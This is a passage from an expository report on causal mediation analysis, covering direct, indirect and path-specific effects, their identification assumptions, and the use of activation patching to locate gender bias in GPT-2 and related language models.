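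Some researchers subtract the CDE from the total effect to get an indirect effect. In VanderWeele's decomposition, the difference is the sum of the other three parts, which is how much of the effect would disappear if somebody fixed the mediator at the baseline. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* therefore goes too far in warning that, when there is an interaction, the difference no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation. For the patient with the bad back, the subtraction gives 5 of the 6 points, which is what banning aspirin would remove, although the TIE is only 3. Robins and Greenland had already shown that this preventable share can be easier to estimate than the direct and indirect effects. A trial that randomises both the treatment and a way of blocking the mediator can estimate it even when interaction makes direct and indirect effects inseparable.

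VanderWeele applied the four-way decomposition to gene variants linked to both smoking and lung cancer. Researchers disagreed about whether the variants cause cancer directly or by making people smoke more. His data covered 1,836 patients with lung cancer and 1,452 people without it. People with two copies of the risky version had about 1.77 times the risk of people with none, an excess of 77%. With cigarettes per day as the mediator and no smoking as the baseline, he attributed 39% of the excess to the CDE, 55% to the reference interaction, 4% to the mediated interaction and 2% to the NIE.

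The four parts suggest that the variants make people's existing smoking more dangerous. This fits earlier pooled studies, which found no link between the variants and lung cancer among people who had never smoked. An analysis with only two parts would have counted 94% of this effect as direct, which would have suggested that smoking hardly matters. The estimates are very imprecise, though. The 95% intervals run from 8% to 101% for the reference interaction and from −11% to 89% for the CDE. Cigarettes per day is also a crude measure, since it doesn't capture how deeply people inhale.

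The mediated interaction remains the hardest part to interpret. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) complain that statisticians often treat it as a nuisance, and use three hypothetical examples to argue that it can be clinically important. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* examines whether smoking causes strokes by widening small veins. It describes mediated interaction as the case in which the mediator affects the outcome only in exposed people, here smokers. The formula also covers cases in which the mediator affects unexposed people. In our example, an aspirin tablet adds 1 point without the drug and 3 points with it, so the mediated interaction is 2.

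### Effects along a chosen path

Pearl also defined the effect transmitted along any chosen set of paths. Suppose the drug comes with a leaflet that recommends aspirin, and that headaches slow recovery. The drug then affects aspirin intake through both the headache and the leaflet, and the headache affects recovery both directly and through aspirin. We want only the effect along the path from drug to headache to aspirin to recovery.

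Holding the headache or the aspirin constant would block this path. Pearl instead changes what each variable responds to:

1. The headache takes the value it would have with the drug.
2. Aspirin intake responds to that headache, but otherwise as if there were no drug and so no leaflet.
3. Recovery responds to that aspirin intake, but otherwise as if the patient had neither the drug nor the headache it causes.

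The path-specific effect is the resulting outcome minus Y(x). The calculation uses one value of the headache for its influence on aspirin and another for its direct influence on recovery. A doctor could not give a patient's headache both values at once, but a programmer can do the equivalent in a neural network by sending different values for one component's output to different later components.

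The NDE and the NIE are the simplest path-specific effects. For the NDE, the changed input travels only along the direct arrow, and for the NIE, only through the mediator. The TIE compares two outcomes in which the direct arrow already carries the changed input, so it includes the interaction and does not isolate a path as the other two do.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Robins and Greenland called their effects "pure" and "total", and Pearl introduced the word "natural". Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are the same as their pure direct and indirect effects. But many later researchers use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect.

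The pure and total indirect effects are easy to confuse. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports that Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect and total indirect effect and renamed both "natural". This is correct for the direct effect, but Pearl's formula for the indirect effect keeps the treatment at its reference value, so it defines the pure indirect effect.

The other usage is convenient because most software for causal mediation analysis reports the NDE and the TIE, which always add up to the total effect, and both can then be called natural. The study of smoking and stroke follows this usage, defining the natural indirect effect as the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. VanderWeele also used the name this way. He suggested that the mediated interaction belongs to the mediated part of the effect, so the TIE is usually the better measure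 of how much of the effect passes through the mediator, though he allowed that the choice can depend on the context.

Research on neural networks also uses "natural indirect effect" in both senses. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. They keep the prompt "The nurse said that" and give a component the value it takes under "The man said that". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), a study of interaction inside transformers, uses the term for the total indirect effect (TIE). It cites Pearl for the definition and explains the difference in a footnote.

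| Formula | Value in the example | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x) | 1 | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect |
| Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x) | 1 | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Y(x') − Y(x', M(x)) | 3 | Total indirect effect | No separate name | Natural indirect effect |

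Two papers could therefore correctly report different "natural indirect effects" for the same attention head and pair of prompts. The values would differ by exactly the interaction. In this report, NIE always has Pearl's meaning, and TIE means the indirect effect with the input at x'.

Even when researchers agree on the names, the label for an effect depends on which input they take as the reference. Suppose we run GPT-2 on the nurse prompt and insert a head's output from the man prompt. If the nurse prompt is the reference, the change in the outcome is the NIE. If the man prompt is the reference, the same change is minus the TIE. To know what a patching experiment measured, a reader has to check which prompt the model ran on and which supplied the inserted value.

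## What must be assumed to estimate these effects from data, 1992 to 2021

A doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, so the mixed outcome Y(x', M(x)) is unknown. Robins and Greenland pointed out that finding it would require a crossover trial without carryover effects. Researchers would have to observe the patient under one treatment, restore the original conditions, and then observe the patient under the other, which is rarely possible.

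Researchers therefore estimate averages over groups of people. An ordinary randomised trial gives the average of Y(x) in one group and of Y(x') in the other. The average of Y(x', M(x)) is harder to obtain, even with unlimited data.

### What two perfect trials leave open

Imagine two trials so large that chance plays no part. In the first, researchers randomise only the drug. Without it, 20% of patients take aspirin and 32% recover. With it, 70% take aspirin and 71% recover. In the second trial, researchers randomise both the drug and the aspirin, and find these recovery rates:

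| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| **No drug** | 30% | 40% |
| **Drug** | 50% | 80% |

Suppose 100 patients all get the drug, but aspirin goes only to the 20 who would have taken it without the drug. The share who recover is the average of Y(x', M(x)). The second trial shows that 50 of the 100 would recover on the drug alone and 80 on the drug with aspirin, but not which patients.

In the worst case, the 50 include all 20 aspirin takers, so only 30 of the other 80 patients recover. The aspirin takers are also the 20 patients who would not recover even with both treatments, so the total is 30. In the best case, the 50 are all among the 80 patients who take no aspirin, and all 20 aspirin takers recover, so the total is 70. The trials are consistent with any total from 30 to 70, so the NDE could be anything from −2 to 38 percentage points, and the TIE anything from 1 to 41.

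Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give the general formula for such bounds and warn against confusing them with confidence intervals, since a larger trial would not narrow the bounds.

### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

A researcher who wants a single number has to assume something about which patients are which. The usual assumption is that patients' aspirin intake without the drug carries no information about how they would respond to the drug:

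Y(x', m) is independent of M(x), for every value m

This assumption is called cross-world independence because Y(x', m) belongs to a world with the drug and M(x) to a world without it. It may hold only among people with the same background, such as age and severity of illness. If so, the researcher does the calculation within each group and averages the results.

Under this assumption, the 50% recovery rate applies to the 80 patients without aspirin and the 80% rate to the 20 with it, so 40 + 16 = 56 recover. Pearl proved the general result, now known as the mediation formula:

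average of Y(x', M(x)) = sum over m of E[Y | x', m] · P(m | x)

Here E[Y | x', m] is the average outcome among people with treatment x' and mediator value m, and P(m | x) is the share of people with treatment x who have that mediator value. The natural effects follow by subtraction:

NDE = sum over m of (E[Y | x', m] − E[Y | x, m]) · P(m | x)

NIE = sum over m of E[Y | x, m] · (P(m | x') − P(m | x))

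In the example, the NDE is 0.8 · (50 − 30) + 0.2 · (80 − 40) = 24 percentage points. The NIE is 30 · (0.3 − 0.8) + 40 · (0.7 − 0.2) = 5 points. The TIE is 71 − 56 = 15 points, so the interaction is 15 − 5 = 10 points. The NDE, NIE and interaction add up to the total effect of 39 points.

The formula contains only quantities that a researcher can observe, so it also works without a trial that randomises aspirin, under three further conditions. After adjustment for measured background, there must be no remaining common cause of

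- the treatment and the outcome,
- the treatment and the mediator, or
- the mediator and the outcome.

Randomising the treatment guarantees the first two assumptions. Unmeasured ability violated the last one in the coaching example, and birth defects violated it in the birth-weight paradox. Each mediator value that the formula uses must also occur under both treatments. If every treated patient took aspirin, there would be no data on the drug without aspirin.

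### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, combined these conditions into one assumption, called sequential ignorability. Among people with the same background, the treatment must be as good as random. Among people with the same background and the same treatment, the mediator must be as good as random too. If C is the background, X the treatment, and t and t' each stand for either treatment value, the two parts are these:

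Y(t', m) and M(t) are jointly independent of X, given C

Y(t', m) is independent of M(t), given X = t and C

Imai and colleagues consider the second line easier to interpret than Pearl's condition, because it amounts to random assignment of the mediator. But t and t' can differ, so it still includes cross-world independence. When the treatment is random given background, their assumption is equivalent to Pearl's.

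Their main example is a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version made students rate public order as more important. They also seemed less tolerant of the Klan, though that difference could be due to chance. The experiment alone can't show whether the first change caused the second, because the researchers randomised the news story but not the attitudes. Conservative students, for example, may care more about public order and also, in some cases, have more sympathy for the Klan. Adjusting for political ideology would help if the researchers had measured it before showing the story.

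Imai and colleagues warn that researchers can't test sequential ignorability directly, even in a randomised experiment. In 1992, Robins and Greenland described another way to estimate the NDE. If the drug's direct effect on each patient is the same with and without aspirin, the NDE equals the CDE, and a trial that randomises both the drug and aspirin can measure it. This condition can't hold for every patient in our example, because the drug adds 20 percentage points without aspirin and 40 with it.

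### An assumption that no experiment can test

Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson objected around 2010 that no experiment can test cross-world independence. Each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so an experiment can reveal Y(x', m) or M(x) for that patient but never both. A researcher can, however, make the other conditions true by randomising the treatment and the mediator. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same point, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still calls the cross-world condition the most controversial of the conditions.

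Pearl's defence, already in his 2001 paper, is that researchers should not try to judge such an independence by itself. They should judge the equations behind it:

M = f(X, e_M)

Y = g(X, M, e_Y)

e_M stands for everything apart from the drug that influences a patient's aspirin intake, and e_Y for everything apart from the drug and the aspirin that influences recovery. The same e_M determines both M(x) and M(x'). If e_M and e_Y are independent, then M(x) carries no information about Y(x', m), and cross-world independence follows. On this view, a researcher only has to argue that no omitted factor influences both aspirin intake and recovery, a claim a doctor can have an informed opinion about.

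Robins interprets the same causal graph more cautiously. In his models, the absence of a common cause implies independence only between variables in the same world. To show how independence could fail between worlds, Andrews and Didelez consider whether knee replacement surgery improves older people's quality of life by letting them walk faster. They imagine a gene that, without surgery, damages the knee and slows walking. With surgery, the knee is artificial, so the gene no longer affects walking, but it makes scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life.

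The gene affects quality of life only through walking speed in people without surgery, and it doesn't affect walking speed in people with surgery, so neither group has confounding between walking speed and quality of life. But Y(x', M(x)) combines a person's walking speed without surgery with that person's quality of life after surgery, and the gene influences both. Cross-world independence therefore fails, although all the other conditions hold.

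Pearl's equations don't hold in this case either, because the gene is part of both e_M and e_Y. Measuring the gene would solve the problem, since cross-world independence holds among people with the same version of it. But a researcher who doesn't suspect such a gene can't discover the mistake, because trials that randomise surgery and walking speed would give the same results as if the mediation formula were valid. Robins and Richardson therefore seem right that trials can't test cross-world independence. Whether that is a reason to give up natural effects depends on how much one trusts background knowledge that no trial could contradict.

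Nobody has found a gene with all these properties, and the error it would cause may be small. Andrews and Didelez simulated the example with 327,680 combinations of parameters. When quality of life was either good or bad, the mediation formula misstated the NDE by at most 4 percentage points in the range they considered plausible. But in one of the worst cases, the true NDE was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7, understating the effect by almost 70%. The bounds for that case ran from −42 to 57 points. Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis for this kind of hidden cause.

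### The recanting witness

In 2001 Pearl noted that some path-specific effects can't be estimated even if his equations hold and all the error terms are independent. He left open which ones, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered that question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

The coaching example shows the difficulty once it includes study time, L, which raises both confidence and exam scores. Four paths lead from coaching to the score:

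1. coaching → score
2. coaching → study time → score
3. coaching → confidence → score
4. coaching → study time → confidence → score

The indirect effect through confidence consists of paths 3 and 4. To calculate it, we need students' scores when their confidence is as it would be with coaching and everything else is as it would be without it. Their study time would then have to take its value with coaching where it affects confidence, and its value without coaching where it directly affects the score. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness.

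A small example shows why no experiment can help. Suppose half of the students study and half don't, whether or not they get coaching. Students who study are confident and the others aren't. A student who studies and is confident scores 10 points, and any other student scores 0. Coaching might change nobody's study time, or it might make every student who studies stop and every other student start. The average of Y(x, M(x')) is 5 points in the first case and 0 in the second, because in the second case no student who studies without coaching would be confident with it. The NIE is therefore 0 or −5, yet any experiment that sets coaching, study time or confidence gives the same average results in both cases.

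Avin and colleagues give a general rule for when experiments can't determine a treatment's effect along the wanted paths. This happens when the treatment affects a variable along a wanted path, and both a wanted and an unwanted path lead from that variable to the outcome. If the error terms are independent, experiments can determine the effect in all other cases.

In one model, AZT, a drug for AIDS, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Researchers can't determine how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. They can determine this for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

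*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that, under Pearl's independence assumptions, data can still determine the effects of coaching along paths 1 and 3. Data can also determine the combined effect of the two paths through study time, but not how much each path contributes.

Stronger assumptions can remove the obstacle. In a linear model, coaching adds the same amount of study time for every student, so a student's study time without coaching determines their study time with it. Assuming that coaching never changes how students rank by study time is also enough, and would rule out the reversal in the example.

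### Random draws in place of a person's own mediator

Other statisticians have switched to a different quantity, the interventional effect. Each person gets a random draw from the mediator values that people with the same background have under the other treatment, instead of the value they themselves would have had under it. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes an early version under the name "standardized" direct effects.

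In the aspirin example, a hospital would give every patient the drug and give a randomly chosen 20% of them aspirin as well. Of those given aspirin, 80% would recover, compared with 50% of the rest, so 56% would recover overall. The mediation formula gave the same figure, but here it requires no cross-world assumption, and the hospital could run the experiment.

The researcher loses the connection with individual patients or students. In the coaching example, no student had an indirect effect, because the half who gained 6 points of confidence couldn't use it and the half who could use it gained none. But a lottery that hands out coached students' confidence would still give some to students who can use it. Confidence would rise by 3 points on average in both halves, and each point adds 2 exam points on average, so the interventional indirect effect is 6 exam points.

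This may be what a school needs to know if it plans to raise confidence in some other way, but it doesn't describe how coaching works. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) discusses criteria for a measure of indirect effects and the assumptions required for interventional effects to meet them.

Interventional effects also may not add up to the total effect when there is a variable like study time, because replacing each student's confidence with a random draw can change the average score even when the draw comes from the same group. In the example above, coached students score 5 points on average. If each of them instead received the confidence of a random coached student, only a quarter would both study and be confident, and the average would fall to 2.5.

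### Splitting the treatment

Robins and Richardson proposed separable effects, for which the researcher imagines dividing the treatment into two components. One affects the outcome only through the mediator, and the other affects it only in other ways. In existing data everyone has both components or neither, but the division gives Y(x', M(x)) a counterpart in a single world, the outcome for a person who has only the second component.

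The drug manufacturer's question fits this definition well. If chemists can remove the ingredient that causes headaches, a trial can measure the new drug's effect directly, and nobody has to control how much aspirin patients take. If the mediation formula predicted 56% recovery and the trial found 40%, at least one assumption was wrong. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) recommends separable effects for drug development because developers may want new treatments that leave out certain causal pathways.

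In return, the researcher must be able to say what the components are and why each acts only along its own paths. This is plausible for a pill with two ingredients but much less so for coaching, because the same encouragement may both raise confidence and teach exam technique.

Study time also prevents any division of coaching into two components from isolating the effect through confidence, because whichever component raises study time will affect the score both directly and through confidence. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) concludes that separable effects have no mediational interpretation in such cases, and that the proposed workarounds change the original causal question.

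## Gender bias in GPT-2, 2020

Researchers studying a neural network can compute the mixed outcome Y(x', M(x)) for every prompt instead of estimating it from group averages. Vig and colleagues describe their study of GPT-2 as a first attempt to interpret language models in this way. Their conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, looks for the components that carry gender bias. A longer article on the same study also examines how these components combine and repeats parts of the analysis on other models.

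Researchers had intervened in language models before. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes on a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word and updates an internal state. They used the probes to adjust that state, and the network then made fewer errors on a test of subject-verb agreement. The result showed that the state matters for agreement, but the study did not separate the direct and indirect effects of an input. Zhao and Hastie's 2019 mediation analysis did not measure indirect effects either.

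### Prompts and outcomes

The outcome in the GPT-2 study is a ratio of two probabilities:

Y = P(anti-stereotypical continuation) / P(stereotypical continuation)

A value of Y below 1 means the model favours the stereotype, and an unbiased model would have a value of 1. After "The nurse said that", the stereotypical continuation is "she", and Y is 0.14.

Because Y varies so much between prompts, Vig and colleagues divide every effect by Y(x):

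TE = Y(x') / Y(x) − 1

NDE = Y(x', M(x)) / Y(x) − 1

NIE = Y(x, M(x')) / Y(x) − 1

Changing "nurse" to "man" raises Y to 13.1, so the total effect for this prompt is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The reported effects are averages over many prompts, and a few prompts with a very small starting ratio can dominate them.

The Professions dataset, which Vig and colleagues use to study neurons, combines 17 templates, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The change of input, "set-gender", always goes against the stereotype by replacing a stereotypically female profession with "man" and a stereotypically male one with "woman".

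For attention heads, the study uses sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets for testing whether a program relies on stereotypes to identify whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model should give a higher probability to "was caring" if it links "she" to the nurse, and to "was screaming" if it links "she" to the farmer. Y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". The change of input, "swap-gender", replaces "she" with "he".

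Winobias supplied 290 usable sentences, including 160 in the part used for the main results, and Winogender supplied 44. The main results exclude sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this removed 73 of the 160 Winobias sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The Winobias results therefore describe sentences on which the model follows the stereotype, rather than typical sentences.

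### What counts as a neuron or a head

In this study, a "neuron" is one number in a layer's output at the profession word's position. The word's initial vector counts as layer 0. These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, so they differ from the feed-forward neurons that Ferrando and colleagues describe.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights instead of the head's output. They took the weights from the run with "he" and kept the vectors that the head combines from the current run with "she". The experiment therefore measures the effect of where a head attends, not of any change in the content it copies. Only the last word differs in these prompts, so the vectors at all earlier positions are the same in both runs anyway.

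### Total effects

The study covers five sizes of GPT-2, plus a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights as a control.

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distil | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.9 |
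| Large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

The effects with random weights are tiny on Professions, so the model must have acquired its sensitivity in training. On Winobias, the effect mostly grows with model size. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately and so learn more of its bias. On Professions, the effect shows no steady trend with size, although it is by far the largest in the XL model.

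A model can have a large total effect on Professions without being biased. Suppose a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but had a ratio of 13.1 after "man". Its total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1, only because it has learned that people refer to a man as "he". A component with a large NIE may therefore carry ordinary knowledge about pronouns as well as a stereotype. In one of the reviews that the NeurIPS conference published with the paper, the reviewer complains that the paper neither defines bias nor connects the measured effect to it.

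There is some evidence that stereotypes contribute. Crowd workers rated how strongly each profession is associated with one gender, and these ratings have a correlation of 0.35 to 0.45 with the logarithm of the total effect, depending on the model. On Winobias and Winogender, the corresponding correlations with employment statistics are only 0.17 to 0.26.

The longer article also reports that effects are much larger for stereotypically female professions, with an average of 129 in GPT-2 small compared with 15 for male ones. Vig and colleagues think this may reflect a narrower view of women's professions in society. But the overall average of 112 requires about 85% of the prompts to be in the group averaging 129, and the published list has 130 male professions and 29 female ones. The two labels may be swapped, perhaps because they refer to the gender of the replacement word.

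### Selecting heads and neurons

When Vig and colleagues measured each head of GPT-2 small separately on Winobias, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. The randomly initialised model showed no such pattern. They then asked how many heads it takes to match the effect of changing all 144 at once. Nobody can test every group, since there are about 770 trillion groups of ten heads. They used two shortcuts:

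- **Top-k** measures the NIE of every head separately and takes the k heads with the largest values. This requires 144 measurements.
- **Greedy selection** starts with the single best head, then tries each remaining head together with it and keeps the one that increases the joint effect most. It repeats this until it has k heads. For ten heads, it requires 1,395 measurements.

Top-k selection evaluates each attention head separately, so it can pick two heads that have the same effect. Greedy selection avoids this, but it never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss two heads that matter only in combination.

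Ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. Greedy selection took the first six from layers 4 and 5, out of layers numbered 0 to 11. In the four smaller models, between 6 and 8% of heads were enough on Winobias, and 4 or 5% on Winogender. Ten heads can match all 144 because many of the others reduce the effect while some increase it, so their contributions largely cancel out.

The three heads with the largest individual effects seem to have different roles. Head 5-10 (layer 5, head 10) attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, the nurse if the pronoun is "she". Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that person, and head 4-6 to the other person. In 2019, Vig had already linked head 5-10 to pronoun interpretation by looking at its attention patterns. The intervention shows that this attention also influences the continuation.

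Greedy selection would have taken too long for neurons, so Vig and colleagues used top-k and added neurons in blocks of 96. Changing about 4% of the neurons, or roughly 400, matched the effect of changing all of them. GPT-2 small has 768 neurons in each layer, which are the numbers it holds at each position, for a total of almost 10,000 including layer 0. Of the selected neurons, 57% came from layers 0 and 1.

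The importance of early layers is partly a consequence of the design. Replacing all of layer 0 at the profession's position is the same as replacing the word, so it produces the total effect. Replacing the last layer's output at that position has no effect, because no later component uses it. The joint effect of a layer must therefore fall from the total effect to zero between the first and last layers, whatever the model has learned. The experiment can still reveal how the effect falls. In GPT-2, it drops sharply after the first layers and then rises slightly in the middle ones.

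### Neurons together and one at a time

In every size of GPT-2, the effect of changing all neurons together is far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

| | Distil | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of separate NIEs** | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| **NIE of all neurons together** | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

The second row repeats the total effects, since changing every neuron at the profession's position turns the nurse run into the man run. In the first row, the separate effects for GPT-2 small add up to less than 4% of the joint effect. Some neurons must therefore have a much larger effect once others have changed than on the unaltered nurse prompt. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, though some of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios, since separate influences that multiply a ratio do not sum to their joint effect.

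In the study, neurons at the same index in neighbouring layers often had similar effects. This overlap makes the gap more surprising, because one would expect double counting to make the sum too large.

On Winobias, the sum of the attention heads' separate effects differs from their joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly work independently and capture complementary aspects of gender bias.

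### When direct and indirect effects add up

For the most influential heads in GPT-2 small, the total effect was roughly the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. The same was true when Vig and colleagues changed all the heads at once. In every model except the smallest, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, so most of the effect passed through changes in attention. The direct effect may come from the pronoun's own vector, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely no matter which professions the sentence mentions.

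The sum is surprising because GPT-2 is highly non-linear. The effects add up only if the pronoun and the attention weights don't interact, meaning that a head's new attention weights change the outcome by the same amount whether the pronoun is "she" or "he" (TIE = NIE). An appendix to the longer article proves that this condition also implies TE = NDE + NIE on the study's proportional scale, because dividing every term by Y(x) preserves the equation.

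To check the condition, Vig and colleagues computed the TIE and the NIE for every head on every Winobias example, divided them by Y(x), and fitted a straight line. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept 0.00, so the TIE was on average about 4% larger than the NIE. The line accounted for 78% of the variation in the TIE (R² = 0.78), so interaction could still be noticeable in particular heads on particular sentences, even if it is small on average.

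Vaidyanathan and colleagues say the interaction is small because only one pronoun in the input changes. But in their test on a gender-bias task, ranking GPT-2 small's attention heads by each of the two indirect effects gave rather different orders, with a rank correlation of 0.603.

The result applies only to attention heads. If all neurons change together, the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero, so the decomposition holds automatically. For smaller groups of neurons, the large gap between the effects of changing neurons separately and together is a reason to expect substantial interaction.

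### Other models and other outcomes

Vig and colleagues repeated the head experiments on Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from what came before. Again, a few heads accounted for most of the effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect.

The results were less clear for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. These are masked language models, which learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. They don't directly give a probability for a continuation of two words, such as "was caring". The study tried six ways of calculating one, which differed in whether they hid only the word being scored or also the words after it, and in whether they included the special markers that the models saw in training. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method and spread out under another, and the total effect on Winobias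 varied between 0.30 and 0.95. Because the results depended so much on the scoring method, the experiments can't show whether bias is organised differently in masked models.

The longer article says that larger versions of a model have larger total effects in all the families tested, but its own figures for Professions show the opposite for masked models. The total effect falls from 3.7 in BERT-base to 1.8 in BERT-large, and from 29.6 in RoBERTa-base to 1.8 in RoBERTa-large.

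The study also used other measures of the outcome in GPT-2, including the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. The same regions of the model stood out, but the effects were less concentrated.

### The pronoun "they"

The main experiments treat gender as binary, which Vig and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. To partly address this, they also changed the profession to "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four smaller models. The neurons involved were also more spread out across layers, with only about 30 of the 100 neurons with the largest effects in GPT-2 small coming from layers 0 and 1.

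Vig and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral references. But "they" may also refer to several people. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", the pronoun could mean the accountant's clients. The experiment can't distinguish the two meanings, so it is weak evidence about the singular "they".

Vig and colleagues also warn that a limited set of templates can't cover every form of gender bias, and that their results may not carry over from English to other languages. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that verbs such as "cried" and "drove" may have gender associations of their own, which the analysis ignores. Another wanted the paper to state the assumptions of mediation analysis, such as the absence of confounding, and suspected that residual connections might violate them. A third asked what developers could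 do with the results, and whether mediation analysis could help build a model without bias.

### Where later studies found the heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, repeated the search for heads in GPT-2 small with a larger set of 5,083 profession prompts, measuring the outcome with the same ratio. The NIE again fell quickly after the top ten heads, but these were mostly in the last layers rather than the middle ones.

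Chintam and colleagues think the choice of dataset may explain the difference. In a profession prompt, heads have to move information about gender from the noun to the last word, where the model predicts the pronoun. The last word of a Winobias prompt is already the pronoun, and the model has to determine whom it refers to. Chintam and colleagues also intervened differently, replacing the heads' outputs instead of their attention weights. It is hard to say whether the dataset or the intervention matters more without an experiment that varies only one of them.

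They also compared mediation analysis with two other methods. One removes connections as long as the model's behaviour on the task stays the same. The other, their own DiffMask+, learns which heads to replace by gradually adjusting a weight for each head, so it can consider heads jointly without testing one group after another. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods. This suggests that, at least for the strongest heads, the choice of method matters less than the choice of prompts.

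*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites studies that also found biased heads in late layers, mainly in the last third of the layers of GPT-J and Llama, and in the last layer of BERT. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by contrast, found the largest differences on Winobias in layers 0 and 8. But it compared activations between sentences without changing them, so it can't show whether those differences influence the output. These studies support the claim that a small share of heads accounts for much of the gender bias, but they don't identify a single location for it across tasks and models.

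### Using the results to reduce bias

Chintam and colleagues also tested whether finding the heads helps to reduce bias. They fine-tuned only selected parts of GPT-2 small on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They then measured bias on Winobias, on the profession prompts, and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. The table gives the average improvement over the original model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

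| Part trained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| Attention in the last four layers | −0.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Ten random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 16.6% |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

On CrowS-Pairs, selecting which heads to train clearly helped, because training ten random heads brought no improvement. On Winobias, random heads did slightly better than the selected ones, and training all the attention in the last four layers did better still. Selecting heads did not protect the model's general ability either, since perplexity rose about as much as with random heads. The effect of replacing a head's output is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of retraining that head.

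In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used mediation analysis to examine models after attempts to reduce their bias. They studied two methods. One adds copies of training sentences with the genders swapped, and the other randomly switches off parts of the network during training to weaken associations between words. These methods lowered the average total effect from 2.9 to 2.0 and 1.9. The neurons that changed most were in the first two layers, including the word vectors, which is consistent with the importance of early neurons in the original study.

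The averages warrant caution because the baseline of 2.9 is lower than the separate averages for male and female professions, 4.0 and 30.2. This is impossible if the overall figure is an ordinary average over the same prompts. Further training on a dataset for detecting toxic comments reduced the total effect to 0.12, far more than either method designed to reduce bias. In the study by Vig and colleagues, the model with random weights also had a total effect of 0.12. The retrained model may have become less biased, or it may have lost much of its ability to predict pronouns. The total effect alone can't show which happened, but the ratio after "man" could. A fall to nearly 1 would mean the model had lost the ordinary use of "he" along with the stereotype.

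More recent studies have extended the approach beyond two genders and beyond text. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses feminine, masculine and neutral sentences, 8,600 of each. It switches off the neurons associated with gender and tests whether the model can then rewrite a sentence in another form without changing its meaning. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces activations one layer at a time in models that process both images and text, to find which layers in each part of the model affect gender bias.

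## Measuring the effect of a concept through altered representations, from 2020

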